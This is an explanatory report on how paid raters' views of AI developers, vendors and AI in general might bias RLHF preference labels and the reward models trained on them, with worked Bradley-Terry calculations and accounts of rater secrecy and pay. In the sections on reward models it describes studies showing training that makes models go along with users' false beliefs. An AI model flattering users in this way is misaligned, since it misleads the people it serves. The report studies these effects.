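# How raters' views of AI developers may bias human feedback data

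## How preference labels are made and where a rater's view of the developer could enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. A person reads two answers to the same question and records which one is better. The companies that build the models (developers) use many of these records to train a second model to score answers, then train the language model further to produce answers that score well. Developers mostly get these records from paid raters, who usually work through a vendor (a contracting firm or online platform that recruits, manages and pays them).

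Raters may have opinions about both companies. If those opinions affect which answers raters pick, they also affect the training data and perhaps the finished model. It is unknown whether this happens enough to matter. No published study seems to have measured both raters' views of a developer and the labels the same raters gave for a production model. The evidence is indirect and comes from survey research, experiments with named sources and work on other biases in ratings. Some of it applies to paid rating work much better than the rest.

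### From two answers to a trained model

A developer first trains a language model to predict text in a very large collection, then usually trains it to imitate good answers that people have written. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a tutorial for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives two reasons for training the model further: qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct answer to imitate, and people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

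The running example comes from PRISM, a research dataset of people's feedback on many different models. The question was who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL, a Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". OpenAI's GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, and that choice is a preference label. Zuma left office in 2018, so this label reflects quality well enough, but in many pairs the two answers are much closer in quality.

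*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes a four-step pipeline. Raters first rank answers by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several raters judged the same answers, the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority vote. The developer then fits a reward model to the combined labels, and finally uses reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

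The reward model is often a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, r, for each answer. The usual link between these numbers and the labels is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a score gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding 5 to every score changes no probability. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made. If raters pick answers like A over answers like B 73% of the time, the scores end up about 1 apart, whatever the raters' reasons. The formula has no term for those reasons, although one could add a term for the rater's attitude to each answer's developer.

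In the last step, developers train the language model to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. They add the penalty because a reward model is always somewhat wrong, and training too hard for a high score teaches the language model to exploit the errors. Some developers instead use direct preference optimization, which trains on the labels without a reward model. This doesn't offer much protection against biased labels, since raters' choices still steer the training.

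### From the developer to the vendor to the rater

Outsiders know little about how preference labels are made commercially. The best public description is probably in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert, a researcher who has bought such data. The developer signs a contract with a vendor, and the two agree on instructions for the task, which are often long and full of corner cases and priorities. The vendor's raters then produce labels in weekly batches. In Lambert's example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, delivery takes six weeks. The first weeks are spent on calibration, and the developer discards a larger share of the early data. By week four or five, the labels should visibly improve the model.

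Companies almost never release the instructions they give raters. OpenAI published the ones for InstructGPT, its 2022 model, but later deleted them, according to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the book.

Developers prefer "on-policy" data, meaning labels on answers from the model family they are currently training, because models differ in how they write and labels on another company's answers help less. Both answers in a typical production task therefore probably come from the same developer. Pairs from different companies appear in research datasets like PRISM and on Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers. A rater who likes one company more than another could easily favor its answer in such a pair, but it is much less obvious how that preference could affect a choice between two answers from the same company.

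Coyne lists the decisions a developer has to make when setting up the process, and a rater's opinion of the developer could affect the labels at each of them. Coyne does not discuss such opinions, so what follows is an extrapolation.

- **Selection.** The developer or vendor decides who may rate and whom to remove for giving too many unexpected answers. People who dislike the developer may never apply.
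- **Instructions.** Coyne gives "Which best fits company policy?" as one possible wording. A question like that puts the company at the front of the rater's mind in a way that "Which answer is better?" does not.
- **Validation.** Many developers compare raters' labels with "gold" labels that their own staff wrote. This should catch a rater who clicks at random. It would probably miss one who gets the clear cases right and leans one way on the close ones.
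- **Aggregation.** A majority vote removes errors that raters make independently. It cannot remove a shared bias, which is an error that many raters make in the same direction.

Human raters supply only some of the preference labels. Developers also have AI models produce them, and they score answers against rubrics, written lists of criteria that a model usually applies. In mathematics, a program can often check which answer is correct, so nobody has to compare answers. Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. People still do some of the work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions synthetic data from other models, as well as workers from data work platforms who do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Its short passage on these workers gives no numbers,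 so how much their choices affect the finished model is unknown.

Ordinary users also supply some labels. For example, OpenAI has shown ChatGPT users two answers side by side and asked which they prefer. Depending on the product, such choices may be used for training or only for evaluation. These users know whose product they are judging, while paid raters may not know.

### Two meanings of "confound"

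The claim that a rater's opinion of the developer "confounds" the labels can be meant in a strict or a loose sense, and which remedies work depends on which sense is meant.

Strictly, a confounder is a common cause of two things whose relationship one wants to measure. In preference data, it affects both which answers a rater sees and how the rater judges them. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) uses the word this way and gives the example of raters who write their own questions. The medical experts in the group ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. A reward model trained on these labels may overrate technical answers, because the raters who would have disliked them rarely saw any.

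The same thing could happen with vendors. Suppose a developer has two models, A and B, whose answers are equally good. It sends all of A's answers to one vendor and all of B's to another, and asks for a score from 1 to 5. The raters at the first vendor have just had a raise, and their good mood leads them to score everything half a point higher than they otherwise would, so A averages 4.0 and B averages 3.5. If the developer builds preference pairs by matching higher-scoring answers with lower-scoring ones, A's answers win far too often, and the reward model learns to favour whatever stylistic habits distinguish A. The choice of vendor is the common cause, because it determines both which model's answers the raters see and what mood they are in.

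Splitting each model's answers at random between the two vendors removes the false gap. Both models then average about 3.75, even though half the raters are still in a good mood. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make the general point that assigning prompts at random breaks the link between raters and prompts. They add that raters still want different things from an answer, and averaging over all of them can hide those differences.

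Their paper doesn't deal with views of developers, but its case of raters writing their own questions applies here too. A rater who distrusts the developer might ask more probing questions than a colleague would, get more evasive answers, and mark those answers down more harshly. How such a rater would behave is speculation, but raters did write their own messages in the interface Anthropic used for its early research on Claude, where they talked with the model and then chose between two replies.

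In the loose sense, a confound is any influence on the label other than the quality of the response. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) use the word this way in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They hypothesize that raters in sustained distress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation, and they propose an audit to check for this. Their numbers are only illustrative, but the arithmetic applies equally to a shared grudge against a developer.

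Suppose 20% of labels come from raters whose view of the developer makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick a certain type of answer. Across all labels, the shift is 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 points, so a pair that would have split 50–50 splits 53–47. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a score gap of about 0.12. Training against the score can magnify this gap. In the idealized case, the odds of the model giving the favoured answer rather than the other one grow by a factor of e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With λ at 0.1, the odds more than triple. Real training doesn't reach this ideal point, and the actual size of the effect would have to be measured.

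A 3-point average shift stays at 3 points however many labels are collected. Raters also come in clusters that share an employer, a pay rate and the same rumours. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much independent information as 48 separate people. In their model, clustering makes the average less precise, so a real shift is harder to tell from chance, but it doesn't make the shift bigger. Nobody has measured the within-group correlation among RLHF raters.

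Random assignment solved the problem of the two vendors, but it does little about the loose kind of confound. If a fifth of the raters tend to prefer a certain type of answer, they will do so whichever pairs they receive.

The loose definition has its own weakness, because it assumes that the rater has an underlying judgment of quality for the other influence to distort. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that this always holds. They accept that raters have a real preference when one answer is clearly better, but argue that on value-laden questions people often form a preference on the spot from whatever cues are available, or have none and answer anyway. When they dropped the least consistent raters from existing datasets, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This work doesn't concern developers, but if a rater has no settled view of which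 answer is better, a feeling about the company is one of the cues that could decide it. An effect therefore seems most likely to appear in close and value-laden comparisons.

### Views of the developer, the vendor and AI in general

A rater whose vendor pays late may be furious with the vendor but still admire the developer, or may not know who the developer is. This anger gives the rater no reason to favor a particular answer. It is more likely to affect how carefully the rater works on all of the vendor's projects, whichever developer ordered them.

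A view of one developer is different because it can affect how a rater judges particular answers, if the rater knows or guesses which developer's model wrote them. Here, "developer attitude" means only a rater's favourable or unfavourable view of the company, separate from their opinion of the response they are rating.

Other raters dislike AI in general, perhaps because they expect it to take their job. That gives them no reason to favour one company's answer over another's. They might still prefer answers in which the model refuses more or makes more modest claims about itself, and their labels would then push every developer's model in that direction.

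These attitudes surely overlap. A worker who blames the developer for the vendor's low pay holds two of them. But a survey question about whether raters "trust AI companies" cannot separate them, which matters because they call for different fixes. Hiding the developer's name, for example, does not address a rater's complaint about the vendor.

### The routes into the label

The best-known way a rater's opinion of a company can affect a label is the halo effect, in which an overall impression of a source influences judgments of its particular qualities. A rater who thinks well of a developer may sincerely find its answer more accurate. Raters may also try to please the developer by choosing the answers they guess it wants, such as cautious ones. Psychologists call this a demand effect. It can occur even if raters don't like the company, as long as they have an idea of who is asking and want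 to keep the work.

A rater's view of the developer could also affect labels through effort, and this may be a more common route. A resentful rater reads less closely, which adds noise, and may fall back on easy cues like length. A rater could also deliberately mislabel, marking the worse answer as better out of protest or spite.

Finally, raters' opinions of a developer affect who does the work. People who object to a developer may turn down its projects, or leave once they learn whose projects they are, and the raters who stay will tend to think better of the company than those who left. This can change the average label even if every label is honest. It can also produce confounding in the strict sense, because the same opinion then influences both which developer's answers a person sees and how that person judges them.

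## When a view of the developer changes a comparison and when it cancels out

A rater's opinion of a developer can change a preference label only if it affects how they judge one answer more than the other. The label records a comparison, so an opinion that lowers the rater's judgment of both answers equally cancels out. A rater who intensely dislikes the developer can therefore give the same labels as one who admires it.

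The Bradley-Terry formula needs two additions to show this. For any one rater:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β[r(A) − r(B) + a(z(A) − z(B))])

Here r(A) and r(B) are how good the two answers would seem to this rater if the rater had no opinion of the developer. The developer attitude, a, is positive for a rater who likes the company and negative for one who doesn't. It applies to a feature of the answer, z, which in the simplest case is 1 if the rater thinks the answer is the developer's work and 0 if not. Attitude and quality share a scale, so a rater with a = −0.4 treats an answer with z = 1 as if it were 0.4 worse than it is. β measures how closely the rater attends to quality. The formula is the usual one with the attitude added when β = 1, and the rater is equally likely to choose either answer when β = 0.

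*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula of nearly this form for AI models that act as judges. The formula gives each judge its own sensitivity to quality and adds a term for whether an answer comes from the judge's own model family. That term is 1 if only the first answer comes from that family, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if both or neither do, as with z(A) − z(B) here.

Some evidence suggests that β differs between people. *PEBS* (2026) adjusted for how each participant in the PRISM dataset used the rating scale, and this improved the Bradley-Terry fit on unseen pairs by 5.7%. Predictions for most people barely changed. The gain came from a minority who used the scale unusually, which isn't quite the same as paying little attention.

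*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that raters misjudge answers by random amounts, independently of one another. Raters who have all read the same news story about a company do not fit that assumption, because the story may bias their judgments in the same direction.

All the values of a and β below are illustrations, not estimates. Nobody has measured a for people who rate answers for a living.

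### When the attitude cancels

If both answers have the same z, then z(A) − z(B) is zero and a drops out, however large it is. Suppose a rater with a = −3 compares two answers from a developer they strongly dislike, with true qualities of 2 and 1. The rater perceives them as −1 and −2. The gap is still 1, so the rater chooses the better answer 73.1% of the time, the same rate as a rater who strongly likes the developer.

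Raters often compare two answers from the same developer's models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a human-rated dataset in which both answers to every prompt came from NVIDIA's Nemotron models. The on-policy data that developers prefer to buy also pairs answers from a single developer, so a general dislike of that developer probably does little harm in the typical production task.

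The reward model can't learn the dislike from such pairs either, because it learns only from differences between the two answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, make this point about answers that agree with a user's false belief and answers that correct it. Only "mixed pairs", with one answer of each kind, can create a reward gap between them. The same holds for answers with z = 1 and z = 0.

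Mixed pairs don't have to be common to affect a reward model, though. If the model fits its data perfectly, the gap it learns depends on how raters choose within the mixed pairs, and the number of such pairs affects only the precision. If 200 out of 10,000 pairs are mixed, the standard error on the win rate in those 200 is about 3.5 percentage points. The developer could easily overlook a lean of 5 or 6 points, but the reward model would still train on it. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that adding a small amount of biased data (less than 1%) with particular formatting patterns noticeably changed a reward model. The experimenters planted those patterns, and formatting is easy for a model to detect, so a vague attitude toward a company would presumably need more data to have the same effect.

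### Pairs in which the answers differ

A rater's view of a developer can most plainly change a comparison when the two answers come from different companies' models. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has many such pairs. Its answers came from 17 models, including ones from Google, Mistral, Microsoft and IBM, and raters compared two answers from different models each time. Some pairs still came from the same developer, since several of the companies supplied more than one model. In the rest, a rater's view of one company could change the choice if the rater guessed which company's model wrote each answer.

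Two answers from one model can also differ in z, because z can be any feature that brings the company to mind. Suppose a user asks whether an AI company treats its contractors fairly. One answer defends the company and the other lists complaints against it. A rater who works for one of its vendors, and has a complaint of their own, may well prefer the second answer for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. (The rater may also know more about the subject than most people, in which case the preference could reflect quality after all.)

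A less obvious case is a refusal that cites the model's guidelines, which reminds the rater that a company wrote them. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given. About 6% cited the model's rules or policies, 70% appealed to ethics, harm or the law, and 23% gave no reason. Drawing on research about how people refuse one another, they argue that the stated reason affects whom the listener holds responsible. They did not study raters' views of developers. If their argument applies to raters, one who resents the company would mark down a refusal that cites company policy more than one that gives no reason. This would affect only about 6% of refusals, unless raters also associate the company with appeals to ethics, harm or the law.

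### Shared attitudes

Take two equally good answers, one with z = 1 (the marked answer) and one with z = 0. Let 60% of raters have a = −0.4 and the rest have no view of the developer. A rater with the negative view picks the marked answer with probability σ(−0.4), or 40.1%. A neutral rater picks it half the time. Across all labels it wins

0.6 × 40.1% + 0.4 × 50% = 44.1%

of the time. A reward model that fits this exactly scores the marked answer about 0.24 below the other, though the two are equally good.

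With 10,000 independent labels on such pairs, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points, and with a million it is 0.05. Collecting more labels therefore makes the developer more certain of 44.1%, when the correct figure is 50%.

Majority voting makes this error larger. If three random raters from the same pool judge each pair, the marked answer wins the vote 41.2% of the time, and with five raters it wins 39.0%. Voting reduces the random variation in raters' choices but not the lean they share. Filtering for agreement has a similar weakness. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected at least three labels per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded pairs where even those were far apart. This sensibly removes careless work, but if most raters lean the same way, the discarded label will more often come from someone who didn't.

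The number of raters who hold an attitude matters more than how strongly they hold it. Suppose one rater in ten has an extremely negative view of the company (a = −5) and the rest have no view. The average attitude is −0.5, about twice as negative as before, yet the marked answer still wins 45.1% of the time. The learned gap is −0.20, smaller than the −0.24 produced by a milder but more widespread dislike. Making these raters' dislike stronger would change almost nothing, because they already reject the marked answer nearly every time and each has only one vote per pair.

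*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when something that affects the labels is missing from the reward model's input, the learned scores rank answers by how often they win against the alternatives, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count. This can give a different order from averaging how much people value each answer. A few raters with extreme views of a developer can therefore do only limited damage, and a mild prejudice shared by most of the workforce is the bigger worry.

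### Opposed attitudes

Raters who like a company may partly offset those who don't. If half the raters have a = +0.8, the other half have a = −0.8, and the answers are equally good, the two groups' effects cancel and the marked answer wins 50% of the time.

Admirers' and critics' biases don't cancel completely when one answer is better. If the marked answer has a true advantage of 1, admirers of the company choose it with probability σ(1.8), or 85.8%, and critics with probability σ(0.2), or 55.0%. The average is 70.4%, compared with 73.1% for neutral raters. Admirers were already likely to choose the better answer, so their bias raises the probability by less than the critics' bias lowers it. As a result, the reward model learns a gap of 0.87 instead of 1.

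Liu and colleagues found the same shrinkage in AI judges that favour whichever answer appears first. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the judgments removes the overall advantage for either answer, but the averages still respond too weakly to quality. For nearly equal answers, the learned gap is multiplied by about 1 − D², where D is the difference between the probabilities of choosing each of two equally good answers. With attitudes of ±0.8, D is 0.38 and the factor is 0.86. The prediction was very accurate on held-out data from 15 AI judges. The same mathematics applies whether the opposing biases come from position or from attitude, but only an experiment could show that human raters follow the formula.

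The loss is small when attitudes are mild but grows quickly as they strengthen. At ±3, raters choose the better answer only 55.1% of the time. The labels would then look as if raters could barely tell the answers apart, even though each camp had a strong preference. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that no single reward function can fully represent raters who want different things, so the developer's score is a compromise between the camps.

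### Scores for one answer at a time

Some raters score one answer at a time, for example from 0 to 4, rather than comparing two. If a rater who resents the developer takes half a point off every answer, the recorded scores include that bias. It cancels out if the same rater scored both answers to a prompt and the developer uses only the difference between the scores, but it remains if a different person scored each answer.

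Training directly on the scores makes this bias worse. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) splits the error that such training minimizes into one part for differences between answers to the same prompt and another for the prompt's average score. Bradley-Terry training ignores the average, so a rater's general grudge against a developer can't bias the model through it, whereas training on individual scores fits the model to the average, including the grudge's effect on it.

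A wrong average score for a prompt does no harm if the developer only wants the best answer to each prompt. But developers also use reward models to select training examples from a large pool of prompts, and a shift in all of one prompt's scores can move the whole prompt in or out of the selection. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted an estimate of each prompt's average from its scores, then kept the top 30% of answers. The order of answers within each prompt stayed the same, but between 23% and 50% of the selected answers changed, depending on the reward model. The new selections were worse by 0.07 to 0.33 points on the 0-to-4 scale, because the averages contained real information about quality.

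Raters' attitudes toward a developer would add false information in the same place. If the raters who handle questions about AI companies dislike those companies, their low scores could train a reward model to give low scores to answers on this subject in general. The developer's filter would then discard many good answers.

Consistent shifts seem harder to average away than random ones. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) simulated errors in the ratings used to train a system that combines several AI judges' scores. Raters who consistently scored up to 2 points too high or too low did more damage than raters whose scores varied at random, and raters who squeezed their scores into a narrow range did the most. The raters were simulated, so the result shows the method's weaknesses but not how often real raters behave this way.

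### Lower effort

When a resentful rater reads less closely, β falls. If it falls from 1 to 0.5, an answer with a true advantage of 1 wins 62.2% of comparisons instead of 73.1%, so the reward model learns an advantage of only 0.5.

If every rater's attention drops by the same amount on every pair, the damage is modest. When attention halves, for example, the gaps between answers' scores also halve, but the ranking stays the same, and the developer can restore the strength of training by halving the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The main harm is that the developer needs more labels. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that when the signal is weak, the information each label carries about quality is proportional to the square of attention, so at half the attention the developer needs about four times as many labels to learn the same thing.

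Uneven attention can also make a Bradley-Terry model rank answers in the wrong order, even when the majority is right in every pair. Xing gives an example with three answers whose true order, from best to worst, is A, B, C. Raters pay close attention when comparing B with C and very little when A is involved. With numbers chosen to fit Xing's pattern, A beats B 55% of the time, A beats C 55%, and B beats C 73%. The best-fitting scores put B above A, because B's large win over C counts for more than A's two narrow ones. A rater who reads coding answers carefully and skims anything that seems to involve company policy might produce a pattern like this without favouring any company.

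It is also unclear whether carelessness weakens the attitude itself. The formula at the start of this section puts a inside the bracket that β multiplies, so a careless rater responds less to everything, including the company. Xing's formula instead adds a default tendency outside the part that attention scales:

log-odds of choosing A = default + β × (true quality gap)

Suppose the better answer has an advantage of 1, but the rater recognizes it as coming from a disliked developer, which subtracts 0.4, and the rater works at half attention. If attention scales the rater's attitude along with the difference in quality, the better answer wins 57.4% of the time. If the attitude applies in full regardless of attention, it wins 52.5% of the time. At zero attention, the better answer wins half the time in the first case, while in the second the rater still rejects it 60% of the time.

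Which version fits probably depends on how the attitude works. If it affects how accurate or helpful the text seems, the rater has to read some of the text for it to take effect, and the first version seems to fit. If the rater recognizes the company and uses its identity to break a tie, the second version seems to fit. Recognizing a brand takes almost no effort, so tired or resentful raters may well rely on it more. This is speculation, and labels alone can't show which version is right, since Xing also proves that choice rates alone can't in general separate quality, attention and default tendencies.

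Differences between vendors can also look like differences in raters' attention. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters from the vendor Scale AI mostly judged one answer clearly better, while raters from a second vendor, Translated, more often called the answers close. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to state clear preferences. But Translated handled the multilingual tasks, which may have been easier, so the questions could explain the difference.

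### From a small gap to a changed model

If raters tend to reject one company's answers, a reward model trained on their labels may learn to give lower scores to that company's style, such as its usual opening lines or its way of hedging. Any developer who trains on the data will then push its own model away from that style.

Reward models can also give a feature more weight than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the training data of four reward models. When only one answer in a pair used jargon, that answer had won 54.4% of the time. They also built new pairs that differed mainly in a single feature and had both people and the reward models judge them. On the jargon pairs, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. Across five features, including length and vagueness, a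 feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

This is partly because a person who slightly prefers jargon still picks the plainer answer fairly often, while a reward model that scores jargon slightly higher ranks the answer with more jargon first whenever the two are otherwise equal. The preference in the training data is a plausible explanation for the models' behaviour, but the correlations don't prove that it was the cause.

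Reinforcement learning can then widen the gap further, since in the ideal case it multiplies the odds of the marked answer by e^(gap/λ), with λ again the strength of the penalty for drifting. For the learned gap of −0.24, and supposing that all answers are equally good, the share of marked answers changes as follows:

| Share before training | After training, λ = 1 | After training, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
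| 2% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 44% | 8% |
| 98% | 97% | 82% |

With λ at 1, a model that began by giving the marked answer 50% of the time ends up giving it 44% of the time, which matches the share of raters' labels that favoured it. With the same labels and λ at 0.1, the model nearly stops giving that answer.

The starting share limits how far behaviour can move. Shapira and colleagues show that the change is proportional to p(1 − p) times a term that depends on the rewards, where p is the starting share. A model that almost never gives the marked answer can't give it much less often. But this limit shouldn't be relied on too much, since the bottom row shows that strong training reduces even a near-certain habit by 16 points.

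Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Even a tiny gap in scores can matter here. If a model gives the marked answer half the time, and marked answers score slightly lower but differ in no other way, the best of four will be marked only when all four are. That happens one time in sixteen. In practice, answers differ in many other ways, which dilutes the effect.

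Shapira and colleagues tested whether the direction of a reward gap predicts whether selecting for reward makes a behavior more or less common. For each of many questions containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that went along with it and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that went along with the mistake scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made agreement with the user more common on those questions and less common on the rest. This supports the mechanism for flattery of users, but it doesn't show whether raters' views of a developer would create a reward gap, or how large it would be.

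The average gap isn't always reliable, either. Under strong pressure, a few exceptionally high-scoring answers can decide the outcome, even if that kind of answer scores poorly on average. Shapira and colleagues also assume unlimited data, which no developer has.

A real difference in quality is perhaps the strongest protection against this bias. In the pool where 60% of raters have a = −0.4, a marked answer that is better by 1 wins 68.0% of the time, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.75 in its favour instead of 1. With λ at 0.1, a model that started out giving the marked answer 50% of the time ends up giving it more than 99.9% of the time, with or without the biased raters. Here too, the bias matters mainly in close comparisons, such as those decided by tone, the wording of a refusal, or how the model talks about the company that made it.

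## What raters know and think about the companies behind their work

A rater's opinion of a company can affect a label only if the rater connects the work, or one of the answers, with that company. The first question is therefore what the rater knows or believes about which developer the work is for (sponsor awareness), and the second is whether the rater likes that developer. Developers and vendors try to limit sponsor awareness.

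Much of what outsiders know about raters' views of these companies comes from two long magazine reports by the journalist Josh Dzieza. *AI Is a Lot of Work* (Dzieza, 2023) draws on interviews with more than two dozen workers around the world, and *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026) on interviews with more than 30. Many of these workers label images or write example answers rather than compare two answers, but they work for the kind of vendor that also supplies preference labels.

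### How vendors hide the client

In 2023, projects on Remotasks, a website that offered small paid tasks, had names like Whale Segment and Pillbox Bratwurst, which didn't identify the client. The tasks were often so small that workers couldn't tell what they were training AI to do. Many also knew little about the vendor, Scale AI, which owned Remotasks. Neither company's website mentioned the other, and one man in Nairobi who had prepared hundreds of recruits for this work learned of the connection from the journalist Josh Dzieza. Scale said it used a separate name because its clients demanded confidentiality.

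The practice was much the same three years later at Mercor, a vendor that recruits professionals to produce training data. Managers call the developer only "the client", and workers who learn its identity are not allowed to tell anyone, including their colleagues. One Mercor agreement lets them describe the job only in general terms, such as improving models "for a top AI lab". Some workers are so afraid of breaking the rules that they make up substitutes for project codenames. In public forums, workers on a project called Raven call it Poe, according to Dzieza's 2026 report.

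Some workers can't check what they have agreed to. Pidoux, Kgomo and colleagues (2026) used European data protection law to obtain the employment contracts and non-disclosure agreements of content moderators in Kenya and Nigeria, who had never received copies. Moderators review social media posts rather than model answers, but outsourcing firms hire them in a similar way to raters. Someone who has never seen the agreement may well assume it forbids more than it does.

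Knowing the vendor doesn't tell a rater which developer the work is for, because a vendor may have several clients. Silva mapped the vendors of five large technology companies in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, written for SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit that studies multinationals. Amazon, Google and Meta had refused in 2025 to disclose their vendors, so Silva relied on media reports, union statements and company publications. Together, the five companies use at least 30 vendors. Amazon appears to use 18, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Those counts total 48, and each vendor can be counted at most three times, so at least nine of the 30 vendors must work for more than one of these three companies.

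### What raters know anyway

Sometimes a vendor tells workers which company they are working for. Mercor invited Lindsay, a graphic designer in Dzieza's 2026 report, to a job tagging Instagram videos for Meta. OpenAI and the vendor Handshake AI asked contractors to upload real work samples and pointed them to a ChatGPT-based tool for removing confidential details, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*. Neither job produced preference labels.

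Project Lily is a much closer case. Cox (2026) uncovered it from leaked instructions and internal messages in *Inside 'Project Lily'*. OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT users' prompts, summarize what each user wants, and then rate and critique a set of ChatGPT's replies. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that ChatGPT users probably don't imagine a contractor analyzing their conversations, so at least that person knew whose product it was.

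In a project like this, knowing the developer may do less harm than expected. All the replies are ChatGPT's, so a general dislike of OpenAI should mostly cancel out. Raters are probably most certain who the developer is when they work on its product all day, and then both of the answers they compare usually come from that developer.

Other raters work out which company they are working for, sometimes because the instructions name a brand or a chatbot. A woman in Texas whom Dzieza calls Anna joined a chat room of 1,500 people training a bot codenamed Dolphin, and later discovered that it was Google DeepMind's Sparrow.

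A rater who looks for the developer can also find the vendor instead. One worker, who was labelling the emotions of people ordering Domino's pizza by phone, searched online and concluded, "I am working for a 25-year-old billionaire." This was presumably Alexandr Wang, who founded Scale AI at 19 in 2016. The worker was bitter about making the vendor's founder that rich for "a couple of bucks a week", but seems not to have learned which company would use the labels.

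Press coverage may help raters narrow down which company their work is for. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as companies with which Mercor places its experts. A Mercor rater who reads this may still guess the wrong one. Lists like this also go out of date. According to Silva, Google announced that it would cut ties with Scale AI after Meta said in June 2025 that it would buy 49% of the company. Yet in October 2026 the European privacy group noyb still listed Google as a customer of Outlier, a Scale platform, in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. Google may have come back, or one of the sources may be wrong, and a rater on Outlier would have a hard time telling which.

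Wrong guesses about which developer is behind a task are hard to document, because someone has to know the right answer. Even a well-informed guess can be uncertain. Victor, a Remotasks worker in Nairobi, had followed instructions nearly identical to OpenAI's, so Dzieza inferred that he had likely been training ChatGPT. The inference is reasonable, but another developer could have borrowed the instructions, or a vendor could have reused them.

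A wrong guess can bias a label as much as a right one. But wrong guesses usually point in different directions, which weakens the shared bias. In the earlier example, 60% of raters had a mild dislike of a company (a = −0.4), and its answer won 44.1% of comparisons with an equally good one. Suppose now that only a third of raters, whatever their opinion, connect the answer with that company, and that the rest have no company in mind. Then only 20% of raters are biased, and the answer wins

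0.2 × 40.1% + 0.8 × 50% = 48.0%

of the time. The reward model learns a gap of about −0.08 instead of −0.24. Secrecy reduces the bias in this example by two-thirds, although nobody designed it for that purpose.

Raters who know which developer they work for are probably clustered, though the calculation assumes they are spread evenly across the workforce. Victor and his colleagues trade tips in WhatsApp groups. Somebody in one group posted a *Time* article about workers who had trained ChatGPT to recognize toxic content for less than $2 an hour, and people there were angry. If one person in a group like this identifies a client, hundreds may soon know. The share of raters who know a developer's name could therefore range from almost none on one of its projects to nearly all on another.

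Many raters probably don't know which developer their work is for, though the number is apparently unknown. They do know that they are on a platform and that their work helps companies train AI, as Dzieza told Marketplace. A rater can therefore act on an opinion of the vendor or of AI in general without knowing who the developer is. The same is true of a rater who dislikes all the large developers, because they would dislike a refusal that cites company policy whichever company wrote the policy.

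### Low pay and unsteady work

Raters have many reasons to hold strong opinions about their work. The most detailed U.S. figures in this report come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published by the Communications Workers of America (CWA). The Alphabet Workers Union (part of CWA) and the nonprofit TechEquity surveyed 160 workers and interviewed 15. Median pay was $15 an hour and the median paid week was 29 hours, which comes to $22,620 over a full year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities.

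Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time.

Two of the findings bear on label quality even if raters hold no grudge. Eighty-seven percent said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. More than half of those who had a target time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Both problems may also make raters' feelings about the company more likely to decide close calls.

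Pay is much lower in Kenya. Remotasks workers there told Dzieza that they earned about $5 to $10 an hour when the platform arrived, but $1 to $3 by early 2023. Kenyan workers have since formed the Data Labelers Association, which wants a code of conduct that guarantees equitable pay, freedom of association, breaks, and psychological support for people who see harmful content. OpenAI told AFP that it has strict rules for its subcontractors on safety, fair pay, and workers' rights, and that it acts on breaches of contract.

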